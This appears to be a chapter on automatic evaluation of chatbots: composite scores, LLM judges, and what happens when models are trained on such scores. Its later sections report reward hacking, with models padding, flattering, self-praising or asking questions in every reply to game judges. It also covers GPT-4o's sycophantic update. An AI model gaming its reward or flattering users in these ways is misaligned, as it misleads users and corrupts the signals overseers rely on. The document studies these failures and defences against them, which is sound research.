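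*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) tested a composite score for whole conversations on three benchmarks. The score averages the outputs of three small models, one each for coherence, likability and depth of topic. The researchers trained these models without human ratings. For instance, they trained the coherence model on real conversations alongside copies with the turns in random order.

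| Benchmark | Conversations | Coherence alone | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, overall impression | 125 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| DSTC9, overall impression | 2,200 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Persona-Eval, mean over seven qualities | 3,316 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Combining the components helped on FED, made no difference on DSTC9 and slightly worsened results on Persona-Eval. The researchers suggest that most of the qualities in Persona-Eval depend on coherence, so the other two components only add noise.

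They attribute the low figures on DSTC9 to longer conversations, which their models have to cut short, and to lower agreement among raters. Agreement was about 0.57 on DSTC9 and mostly above 0.8 on FED. Treating these figures as reliabilities limits any score's correlation with the ratings to about 0.75 on DSTC9 and 0.89 on FED. That difference would lower a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.55, so disagreement among raters explains only a small part of the drop to 0.23.

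FED was also not a fully independent test of the score. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the three components by analysing FED's human ratings, partly according to how closely each quality correlated with the overall impression. This may have inflated the result, although the component models were not trained on the ratings.

The study also tested the hierarchical score of Phy and colleagues, which had reached 0.68 on single replies. Averaged over the chatbot's turns, it reached only 0.24 for the overall impression of FED's conversations, so a score that does well on single replies may not do well on whole conversations.

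### Ratings from Alexa users

Most of these datasets use ratings from researchers or paid raters. In *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) instead predicted the ratings that members of the public gave one team's chatbot in Amazon's fifth socialbot competition. They used about 13,000 conversations of at least five turns, each rated from 1 to 5, and set aside about 1,300 for the final test.

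Their composite score has four kinds of component. The first is the number of turns. The second is a set of six flags that record, for example, whether the user was angry or confused, or whether the conversation went round in circles. A small language model sets these flags, and the researchers checked each one against their own labels on 50 conversations. The third is the average rating from an encoder model, which rates each reply based on the previous five turns. The fourth is a rating of the whole conversation by an LLM judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Winata and colleagues used, combines the components.

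| Method | Pearson correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| LLM judge with a prompt | 0.225 |
| LLM judge trained on user ratings | 0.264 |
| Length and flags | 0.308 |
| Encoder trained on user ratings | 0.325 |
| Length, flags and encoder | 0.387 |
| Length, flags, encoder and trained judge | 0.404 |

The combination clearly beat the prompted judge, which did poorly partly because it gave mostly 2s and 3s and never a 5. Adding the trained judge to the other components changed little, and the gain was not statistically significant in cross-validation. With 1,300 conversations, the 95% interval for the final figure is about 0.36 to 0.45, far narrower than the interval for twelve chatbots.

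A correlation of 0.404 means that a straight line through the scores accounts for about 16% (0.404²) of the variation in ratings. Only one user rated each conversation, so we can't measure how much people agree with each other, or tell how close this correlation is to the best possible result.

All the conversations also involve the same chatbot, and there are signs that the score would not work as well on another. The encoder had already been trained on five other dialogue datasets, but before it was trained on these ratings, its correlation with them was about −0.05. Conforto-López and colleagues are uncertain how far their methods would carry over.

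### A human reference point

Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, object to testing measures by correlation alone. Correlation assumes that the relation between score and rating is the same everywhere, and it is distorted by ties and lopsided ratings. It also has no human reference point, so a correlation of 0.5 may be poor on one task and close to the best achievable on another.

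They propose to train a regression that predicts people's ratings from a measure's output, then compare its average error, E, with two others. E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and Eₕ is a single rater's error in predicting the consensus of the other two. The quality of the measure is

Ψ = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − Eₕ)

If the error is 1.2 for a blind guess (E₀), 0.4 for a human rater (Eₕ) and 0.8 for the measure (E), then Ψ = (1.2 − 0.8)/(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the measure's error is halfway between that of a blind guess and that of a human rater.

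The study covers 10,038 pairs of texts in ten languages. For each pair, language models wrote two versions of one text in the style of the other. Three raters judged each version's style, factual accuracy, usability and leakage (unwanted content copied from the style sample). The 32 measures ranged from counts of matching characters to recent LLM judges.

On style, all the measures together reached 0.78. The best single measures, sentence-embedding similarity and a count of word-for-word overlap, tied at only 0.43. They beat the LLM judges even though their Spearman correlations with the style ratings were only 0.07 and 0.03. The embedding measure rose with the ratings in most languages but fell as they rose in Frisian and Japanese, so the correlations cancelled out in the average. The regression learns the direction separately for each language, which requires human ratings in each one.

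Combining measures helped less on factual accuracy and leakage, where a single measure often carried most of the useful information.

The 0.78 may be too high an estimate for a new system. Jangra and de Wynter kept both versions of a text out of training when they tested on either, but the same nine language models generated versions for both training and testing. A regression on dozens of measures could pick up patterns typical of a model and use them to predict its usual rating.

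Ψ also depends on how closely the human raters agree with each other. On style and usability, it was lower in languages where raters agreed more closely, because a reliable rater is harder to match. On Japanese usability it exceeded 1 because one rater often disagreed with the other two. A high Ψ can therefore reflect inconsistent raters rather than a good measure.

The study also shows how much results improve when a test includes only clear cases. For factual accuracy, a simple count of edited characters had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 over all versions. On pairs with a gap of at least 2 points and a majority of raters agreeing on the order, its agreement was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two figures use different scales, but the second test is also much easier.

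### Composite scores against LLM judges

In both 2026 studies, a composite score beat a single LLM judge after the researchers fitted the composite to ratings from the same source as the test. Composite scores with weights from elsewhere have done worse. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) tested two such scores on 100 everyday conversations and 60 conversations about supplied facts.

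The first, DialogRPT, was trained on Reddit data. It adds predicted upvotes and discussion length, subtracts a measure of how many people respond, and multiplies the result by an estimate of how relevant and human the reply seems. The second, UniEval, uses a small language model to answer yes-or-no questions about qualities such as relevance. The table gives Kendall correlations with people's overall ratings.

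| Measure | Everyday conversations | Conversations with facts |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The judge did much better, but its score was also partly a composite. Vasselli and colleagues asked it for several ratings, such as content and relevance, and averaged them with its overall rating because this gave the best agreement with people.

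Fitting on the right data therefore seems to matter more than choosing between a composite score and a judge, although AutoMetrics had no clear lead over a good judge on chatbot helpfulness. A team with no ratings of its own would probably do better with a strong judge than with a composite score that uses someone else's weights. A team with a few hundred ratings can include the judge as one component of the score and test whether the other components improve the result.

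### Damaged and rephrased replies

A score that agrees with people on ordinary replies may still misjudge unusual ones. The shop can test this directly by changing replies in ways that have a known effect on quality. The score should fall when a reply gets worse and stay about the same when only the wording changes.

Vasselli and colleagues tested the first half of this rule with up to 20 bad or altered replies per conversation. Some were stock phrases that ignored the conversation, some repeated what the other speaker had just said, and some were good replies altered by scrambling the grammar or adding a speaker's label at the front. The table shows how often three measures failed to rank the original reply higher in the everyday conversations.

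| Measure | Speaker label | Stock phrase | Bad grammar | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted rating | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

UniEval usually preferred a copy of the previous message to a real answer. The researchers suggest this happens because evaluation models are often trained with random replies from other conversations as examples of irrelevance, so they treat anything from the same conversation as relevant. On the conversations with facts, the failure rate for repetition was only 4%, so a test on those conversations alone could have missed the problem.

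The two GPT-4o versions differ only in how they produce a rating. One uses the number the model writes, and the other averages the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The first agreed slightly better with people (0.56 against 0.53) but failed more often. It gave many ties, which explain most of its failures on speaker labels. Those ties are minor faults, because a speaker label hardly changes what the reader learns. Preferring an echo to an answer is much worse, so a single average failure rate can mislead.

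These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the tests need no human ratings, so a shop can repeat them whenever it changes its judge.

To test the second half of the rule, staff could take 50 correct replies and write two new versions of each, one that rephrases it and one that omits a condition, such as "only if they are faulty". If rephrasing typically moves the score by 0.05 and omitting the condition lowers it by 0.02, the score can't be used to check for the condition, however well it correlates with ratings. The summed medical rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* failed in a similar way.

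### Correcting the score with a few human ratings

A score that is too biased to replace human ratings can still reduce the number the shop needs. Prediction-powered evaluation uses a small set of rated replies to correct a cheap score on a much larger set. Gao and colleagues apply it to the question of how far one system is ahead of another:

estimated lead = λ · (average score lead on unrated messages) + average of (human lead − λ · score lead) on rated messages

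Here λ sets how much to rely on the score. Suppose the shop compares a new chatbot with its old one, using λ = 1. On 5,000 unrated messages, the new chatbot's composite score is 0.10 higher on average. On 100 rated messages, its average lead is 0.09 by the composite score but only 0.02 by human ratings. The estimated improvement is 0.10 + (0.02 − 0.09) = 0.03, so the score greatly overstated the improvement.

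If the rated messages are a random sample of the same traffic, the score has the same expected lead in both sets. The two λ terms then cancel on average, leaving the human lead, however biased the score is. The score only reduces the random error. The best λ is close to the slope from regressing human leads on score leads, so the human ratings and the score don't need to use the same scale.

When there are many more unrated than rated messages, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across individual messages, between one system's lead in human ratings and its lead in score. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, so 64 ratings per system combined with the score are as informative as 100 ratings without it. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. A negative correlation of the same size saves just as many ratings, because λ becomes negative.

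Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations with full human ratings, treating most of the ratings as missing. When they used one LLM-based measure alone, its 95% intervals contained the true lead only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with few ratings, the standard significance test can report differences too often, so they recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly changing signs.

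Giving both systems the same texts also helped. Using different texts raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Two chatbots can answer the same single message, but longer conversations soon diverge, so the shop would have to correct each chatbot's average separately. The saving then depends on the correlation within each chatbot's conversations. With the Alexa study's correlation of 0.404, the shop would need about 16% fewer ratings, a saving of one in six.

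Gao and colleagues tested only translation, so the savings for chatbots have yet to be measured. The correction also applies only to averages, so it does not help a program choose between individual replies.

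## What happens when a system is selected or trained on the score

The tests of agreement described so far use a fixed set of replies. Using the score to choose replies or train a chatbot changes which replies customers see and favours those that score better than they deserve.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure used as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways such a measure can fail.

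In the regressional variant, the score is quality plus random error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a large positive error. If a chatbot writes ten equally good replies and sends the one with the highest score, random error alone determines which one it sends.

In the extremal variant, a pattern that holds for ordinary replies fails for unusual ones. Among answers of 20 to 100 words about returning headphones, the longer ones may well be more helpful, but a 2,000-word answer would be too long.

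In the causal variant, a component of the score correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, staff who know the returns policy may also be more likely to greet customers, so greetings predict correct answers, but teaching a chatbot to greet people does not teach it the policy.

The adversarial variant needs someone with a different goal. Suppose a company that sells chatbots learns that the shop ranks them by how similar their answers are to its reference replies. The company could pad every answer with phrases from the shop's website. Training can produce the same padding by trial and error, even if nobody intends it.

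### Selecting the best of many replies

The cost of random error is easy to calculate. Suppose a reply's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. For a reply whose score is 2 points above average, the expected quality is

2 × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 2 × 1/2 = 1

point above average. The other point is error. Equal variances mean a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality, which is better than most chatbot scores achieve against human ratings. In this model, the expected gain is the score's lead times the squared correlation, so with a correlation of 0.4, a lead of 2 points is worth only 0.32.

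Random error of this kind reduces the benefit of selection but never reverses it, whereas a rare and serious flaw in the score can reverse it. In the next example, quality and error both have a variance of 1, but one reply in a hundred copies the customer's question word for word. Such a reply is 3 points worse than average, yet it scores 7 points above average because its similarity to the customer's message is perfect. The table gives the expected quality of the highest-scoring reply relative to an average ordinary reply.

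| Candidate replies | Random error only | With the copying flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −1.25 |

If 1 in 100 replies copies the user's question, a set of five candidates contains a copy 5% of the time, and selecting the highest-scoring candidate still helps. A set of a hundred contains at least one copy 63% of the time, and a copy then almost always gets the highest score. A test on ordinary replies would hardly reveal the problem, since 99 in 100 of them don't copy the question.

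In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise. Noise differs from one reply to the next, so a model can't learn to produce it. Bias depends on features of the text, such as a copied question, and training makes features that score well more common. Training that increases bias without improving quality is usually called "reward hacking".

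### A chatbot that kept asking questions

The experiment by Jaques and colleagues is an early example with a published formula. They put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. From these records they calculated seven rewards, whose weights add up to 1.

| Component | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.157 | A question word or question mark in the chatbot's reply |
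| Laughter | 0.153 | Each "ha" the user writes |
| Words elicited | 0.148 | The length of the user's answer |
| Positive tone | 0.142 | Happy emojis predicted from the user's message |
| Improving tone | 0.142 | The user's happiest message comes after the unhappiest |
| Similarity | 0.138 | The reply's closeness in meaning to the user's message |
| Conversation length | 0.120 | The number of turns |

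Jaques and colleagues point out that the chatbot can easily exploit the question reward by itself, and they class the other rewards as depending on the user. But the similarity reward is also at least partly under the chatbot's control, because the chatbot can raise it by repeating what the user has just said.

The new models learned from the recorded conversations rather than live ones so that the researchers could check the models before anyone talked to them. The method, Q-learning, predicts how much reward will follow from each of 20,000 possible next words, and the model learns to favour the word with the highest prediction. For words that rarely occur in the records, the prediction is little better than a guess, and the highest of thousands of guesses is usually too high. This is the regressional problem again. A fixed set of records can't correct these overestimates the way users'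 disappointing reactions would in live training.

The model trained this way asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", its answer began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." The formula gave credit for questions. No component rewards long replies from the chatbot, so the length may come from the inflated predictions.

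### Keeping a model near its starting point

Jaques and colleagues' remedy was to penalise the model for moving away from the one they started with. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model writes reply y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is 0 when the two models behave identically. The researchers applied the penalty word by word. If training raises a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty for using that word is β × ln 50, or about 3.9β. With their β of 2, this would cancel 7.8 points of reward. The model can still choose cheerful words, which the original also used, but strings such as "where did you say to me?" are penalized heavily.

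Ninety crowdworkers then talked to the models and gave 718 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. Average quality was 2.38 with the KL penalty and 1.87 without it, and average fluency was 3.24 with it and 2.36 without. The margins of error for quality were 0.39 and 0.30, so the two ranges overlap. The significance test compared the total of five ratings between all the penalised models and all the others, so it supports the penalty in general more than this difference in quality.

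The penalised models also drew better reactions from users than the starting model did, as measured by the reward formula, but their quality ratings were no higher. The penalty had therefore prevented most of the damage, but increasing the reward had not measurably improved the conversations. Jaques and colleagues think this is because the rewards leave out part of what makes a conversation good.

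The headphones example shows why a KL penalty can't make up for a wrong score. In theory, the model that maximises the penalised objective gives each reply a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(reward/β). Suppose the original model writes the correct, blunt reply A six times as often as the polite, wrong reply B. A's original score is 0.414 and B's is 0.595.

| Strength of the penalty | Times the trained model writes B for each A |
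|---|---|
| No training | 0.17 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| β = 0.02 | about 1,400 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, while a weak one lets it give the wrong reply almost every time. No setting makes the correct reply more common relative to the wrong one. A strong penalty is safer when the score is in doubt, but training then achieves little. The medical tests in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are consistent with this, since a moderate KL penalty reduced the loss of quality but did not remove it.

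### Do conflicting aims prevent gaming?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues, from the same research group, argue that their hybrid metric is harder to exploit in realistic conversations because it combines conflicting objectives. The training reward includes most of the metric's components, so the training experiment is a fair but inexact test of this idea.

Combining several aims in one score protects against an exploit only if the exploit lowers another component. Asking a question in every reply earned the full question credit, and no component checked for grammar, sense or repetition. Users who tired of the questions might have written less and left sooner, which would have lowered two other components. But the model was learning from old conversations, and few if any of those users had talked to a chatbot like this one, so these possible losses had no effect on training.

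The claim applies only to realistic conversation, and the unpenalised model's replies were not realistic. Realism came from the KL penalty, which was not part of the mix. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warn against training directly on their metric when a chatbot is talking to itself. They suggest pairing the chatbot with a fixed one, or adding a second model that learns to tell real conversations from artificial ones. With these precautions, the claim is that conflicting aims help once something else keeps the language natural.

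Jaques and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time, all with the KL penalty, and the results give further reason to doubt the value of mixing rewards.

| Reward | Rated quality |
|---|---|
| Positive tone | 2.47 |
| Questions | 2.29 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 |
| Users' up and down votes | 2.14 |
| Words elicited | 2.11 |
| Improving tone | 2.02 |
| Laughter | 1.96 |
| Similarity | 1.93 |

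Similarity alone gave the lowest quality, which is a warning against giving it most of the weight in a composite score. The seven rewards together, trained in much the same way, reached 2.33, slightly below positive tone alone. These differences are uncertain, with margins of 0.3 to 0.4, but there is no sign that the mixture was better than its best component. Rewarding questions came second, although it had produced the worst exploit in the unpenalised model, so whether a component does harm depends on how far training can push the model towards it.

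### A new signal in an existing mix

When two aims conflict, a change of weights can determine which one the system favors. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

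OpenAI has not published the formula, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on the votes. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the votes, the honest reply leads by 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. With equal weights, it trails by 0.05, so training rewards flattery even though the main signal has not changed.

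Before the release, the model did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The company has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training with and without the votes, so it is unknown how much the votes contributed.

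The shop should retest the whole score after adding a component. Ratings from a customer satisfaction button, for example, could easily offset the penalty for misstating the returns policy, because customers like to hear that they can have their money back.

### Similarity as a training reward

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model on a score close to the simplest form of a composite. Given part of an everyday conversation, the model wrote what the next speaker would say. The reward was the sum of two scores from an LLM judge, which gave up to 1 point for similarity in meaning to the real reply and up to 1 for including all of its information. Both the model and the judge were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and the training set had 76,052 examples.

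The reward rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning first. Two annotators then compared 100 attempts by each version with the real replies, without knowing which was which. The table also gives a measure of how probable the real replies were under each model, where values closer to 0 are better.

| Training | Preferred over the real reply | Log-probability of the real reply |
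|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | −3.56 |
| Judge's score | 0% | −4.4 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | 0% | −10.2 |
| Copying real replies | 47.25% | −1.72 |
| Predicting real replies, with reasoning | 49.75% | −1.24 |

The models trained on the score never won a comparison. They wrote long, over-friendly replies, confirmed details for no reason, repeated recent messages word for word, or put several possible answers in brackets. A reply that includes everything the other person might have said probably includes what they did say, so it can score well on completeness. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviors, but Gandhi and colleagues report that the length reward led to new exploits.

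Part of the problem was the judge. The researchers chose this small model because its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with people's. But those correlations don't guarantee that the small judge agrees with people. If both were exactly 0.5, its correlation with people could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The exploits also worked less well on Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. The KL penalty was weak too, with β reported as 0.001 in the main text but 0.01 in the table of settings.

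Learning directly from human replies, without a composite score, worked much better here. This approach suits a task where the aim is to sound like a person. A shop could likewise train on its best staff's answers, if the answers are correct and it has enough of them.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

A better judge prevents some of this damage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using the usual weighted sum of rubric criteria. They ran the same training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which had no influence on training, checked the results. On replies from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria,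 while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout | |
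| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was not real. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with this judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds. In 36% of 53,447 cases, a judge accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the reply only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. A judge that makes these errors might accept "faulty headphones can go back" as stating that *only* faulty ones can, and so pass a reply that leaves out the condition.

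However, even a strong judge can't apply criteria that are missing from the rubric. When panel members used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

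The researchers suspect that quality fell because the rubrics were unbalanced. About 90% of the weight was on things a reply should contain and only 9% on things it should avoid or get right. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it can ramble or mislead. After training, replies met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance a rubric to see whether quality would recover. They also trained each configuration only once. The panel members are language models, although their agreement with medical and scientific experts was about as high as the experts' agreement with one another.

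The shop's score partly fills this gap by penalizing replies that misstate the policy, and a veto would be a stricter safeguard. But either can stop only the faults its detector catches, and training will tend to produce the faults it misses.

### Limits on single components

The cap limited how much reward a single reply could earn for questions, but the unpenalised model still earned the reward every time by including a question in each reply.

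Making the component smaller may not be enough either. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by adding a known flaw to a rubric score:

reward = rubric score + α · b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular surface feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. In the main tests, α was 0.5. The features were certain words, a blessing or good wish, praise for the reply itself and a set format. A politeness bonus works the same way, except that the designer adds it on purpose.

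The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on health questions, giving a bonus for one feature at a time. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the plain rubric score stalled or fell. This began as early as step 68 for good wishes in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in general ones. The researchers suspect that in the other two combinations the model used the feature too rarely at first for the bonus to reinforce it.

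In both subjects, exploitation started earlier for features that were more strongly associated with good answers early in training, although each subject had only three exploited features. This is a problem for a style bonus with fitted weights, because a designer includes politeness when it is associated with high ratings.

Training with a bonus sometimes left the model worse than no training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Ordinary rubric training raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the good-wishes bonus gave 43.2, slightly above the untrained model but without most of the gain from ordinary training.

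Wang and colleagues also varied α from 0.3 to 1.0 in some of the combinations. A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation, but once exploitation began, the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast it spread. In the format test, for example, the share of replies with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every setting. A small bonus therefore delays exploitation, and a short training run may end before it begins. For longer runs, it is safer to leave out a style bonus that the chatbot can earn with a stock phrase, or to give it only to replies that are already correct.

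### Rubric Dropout

A long rubric allows another kind of limit. In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, the training program removes a random part of the rubric at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion pays off only some of the time. With K criteria, the reward is

R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

where sₖ and wₖ are the mark and weight of criterion k, as before, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion is in use at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria always stay in. All 16 replies that the model writes to the same question face the same criteria, because otherwise one could beat another just by getting an easier list. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one go, so the method costs nothing extra.

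Suppose two replies each lead the average of their group by 1 point on the full rubric. One owes its lead to a single criterion and the other to ten criteria worth 0.1 points each. If the program keeps each criterion with a probability of 0.5, both leads average 0.5 points before rescaling. But the first lead is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.16. The training signal is therefore steadier for the broadly better reply than for the one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

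The researchers trained models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score for the model fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and every answer late in training ran to the length limit, much like the 30-token replies of 2019.

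The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
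| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped or made no difference in every case except one: dropping 60% in the medical test with the largest model gave a slightly worse result than dropping nothing. The best rate varied without a clear pattern. There was only one run per setting, so the smaller differences may be chance, and there were no human ratings. The consistency across model sizes and subjects is more convincing than any single result.

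Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric contains both "is well organised" and "has a clear structure", dropping each with a probability of 0.5 removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes both half the time, and this version did better in both subjects at all three sizes. The opposite approach gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current replies. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

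Rubric Dropout can't add a criterion that the score lacks. It also doesn't suit the three-term headphones formula, because a training step that dropped similarity and the penalty would train the chatbot on politeness alone.

### Stopping in time with a separate judge

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training near the peak may help more than dropout. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model reached 67.5 before declining, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout hardly changed the peaks and mainly slowed the decline after them.

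The training score keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop training. A separate judge can, provided that its marks never enter the reward. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but they ran it only every 20 steps. The separate judge should also assess some replies without the rubric, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, a panel that used the rubric would have approved a model that the same panel rejected without it.

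Choosing the best of thirty saved versions by a second judge's marks is also selection, so the winner's mark will be a little too high. A final check on new questions corrects this.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten replies to each question, and then compare how probable the same model finds those replies with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to do without the rubric what it would do with it. Within each training run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. It needs further testing, and because it starts from the rubric, it probably shares the rubric's omissions.

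### Fresh ratings and refitted weights

Human ratings collected before training describe replies that the chatbot may no longer write, so the shop needs a new sample of ratings after each round of training. It can use these to correct the average score, as before, but the correction will save fewer ratings if training has weakened the link between the score and people's judgement.

Some evidence suggests that repeating the process helps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected new comparisons from people talking to their latest models and retrained about once a week. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on the same amount of older data. But that work used a reward model learned from people's choices, and a composite score with only a few weights can adapt less.

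Refitting the weights on the new ratings alone can fail completely if training has made a component constant. Suppose that 40 of the shop's first 100 rated replies ended with a question and averaged 3.6, while the other 60 averaged 3.2, so the fitted weight for a question is +0.4. After training, every reply ends with a question, and 100 new ratings average 2.8. A regression on the new ratings can't estimate a weight for questions, because it has no replies without one to compare. If it uses both sets of ratings, replies with a question average 3.03 and those without still average 3.2, so the weight becomes −0.17.

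Training on this new weight would teach the chatbot never to ask questions, even though they were useful when only some replies had one. The repetition annoys customers, and no single weight on questions can capture that. The shop needs a new component that counts consecutive replies that contain a question, and the shop will learn this only by reading the conversations that people rated badly.
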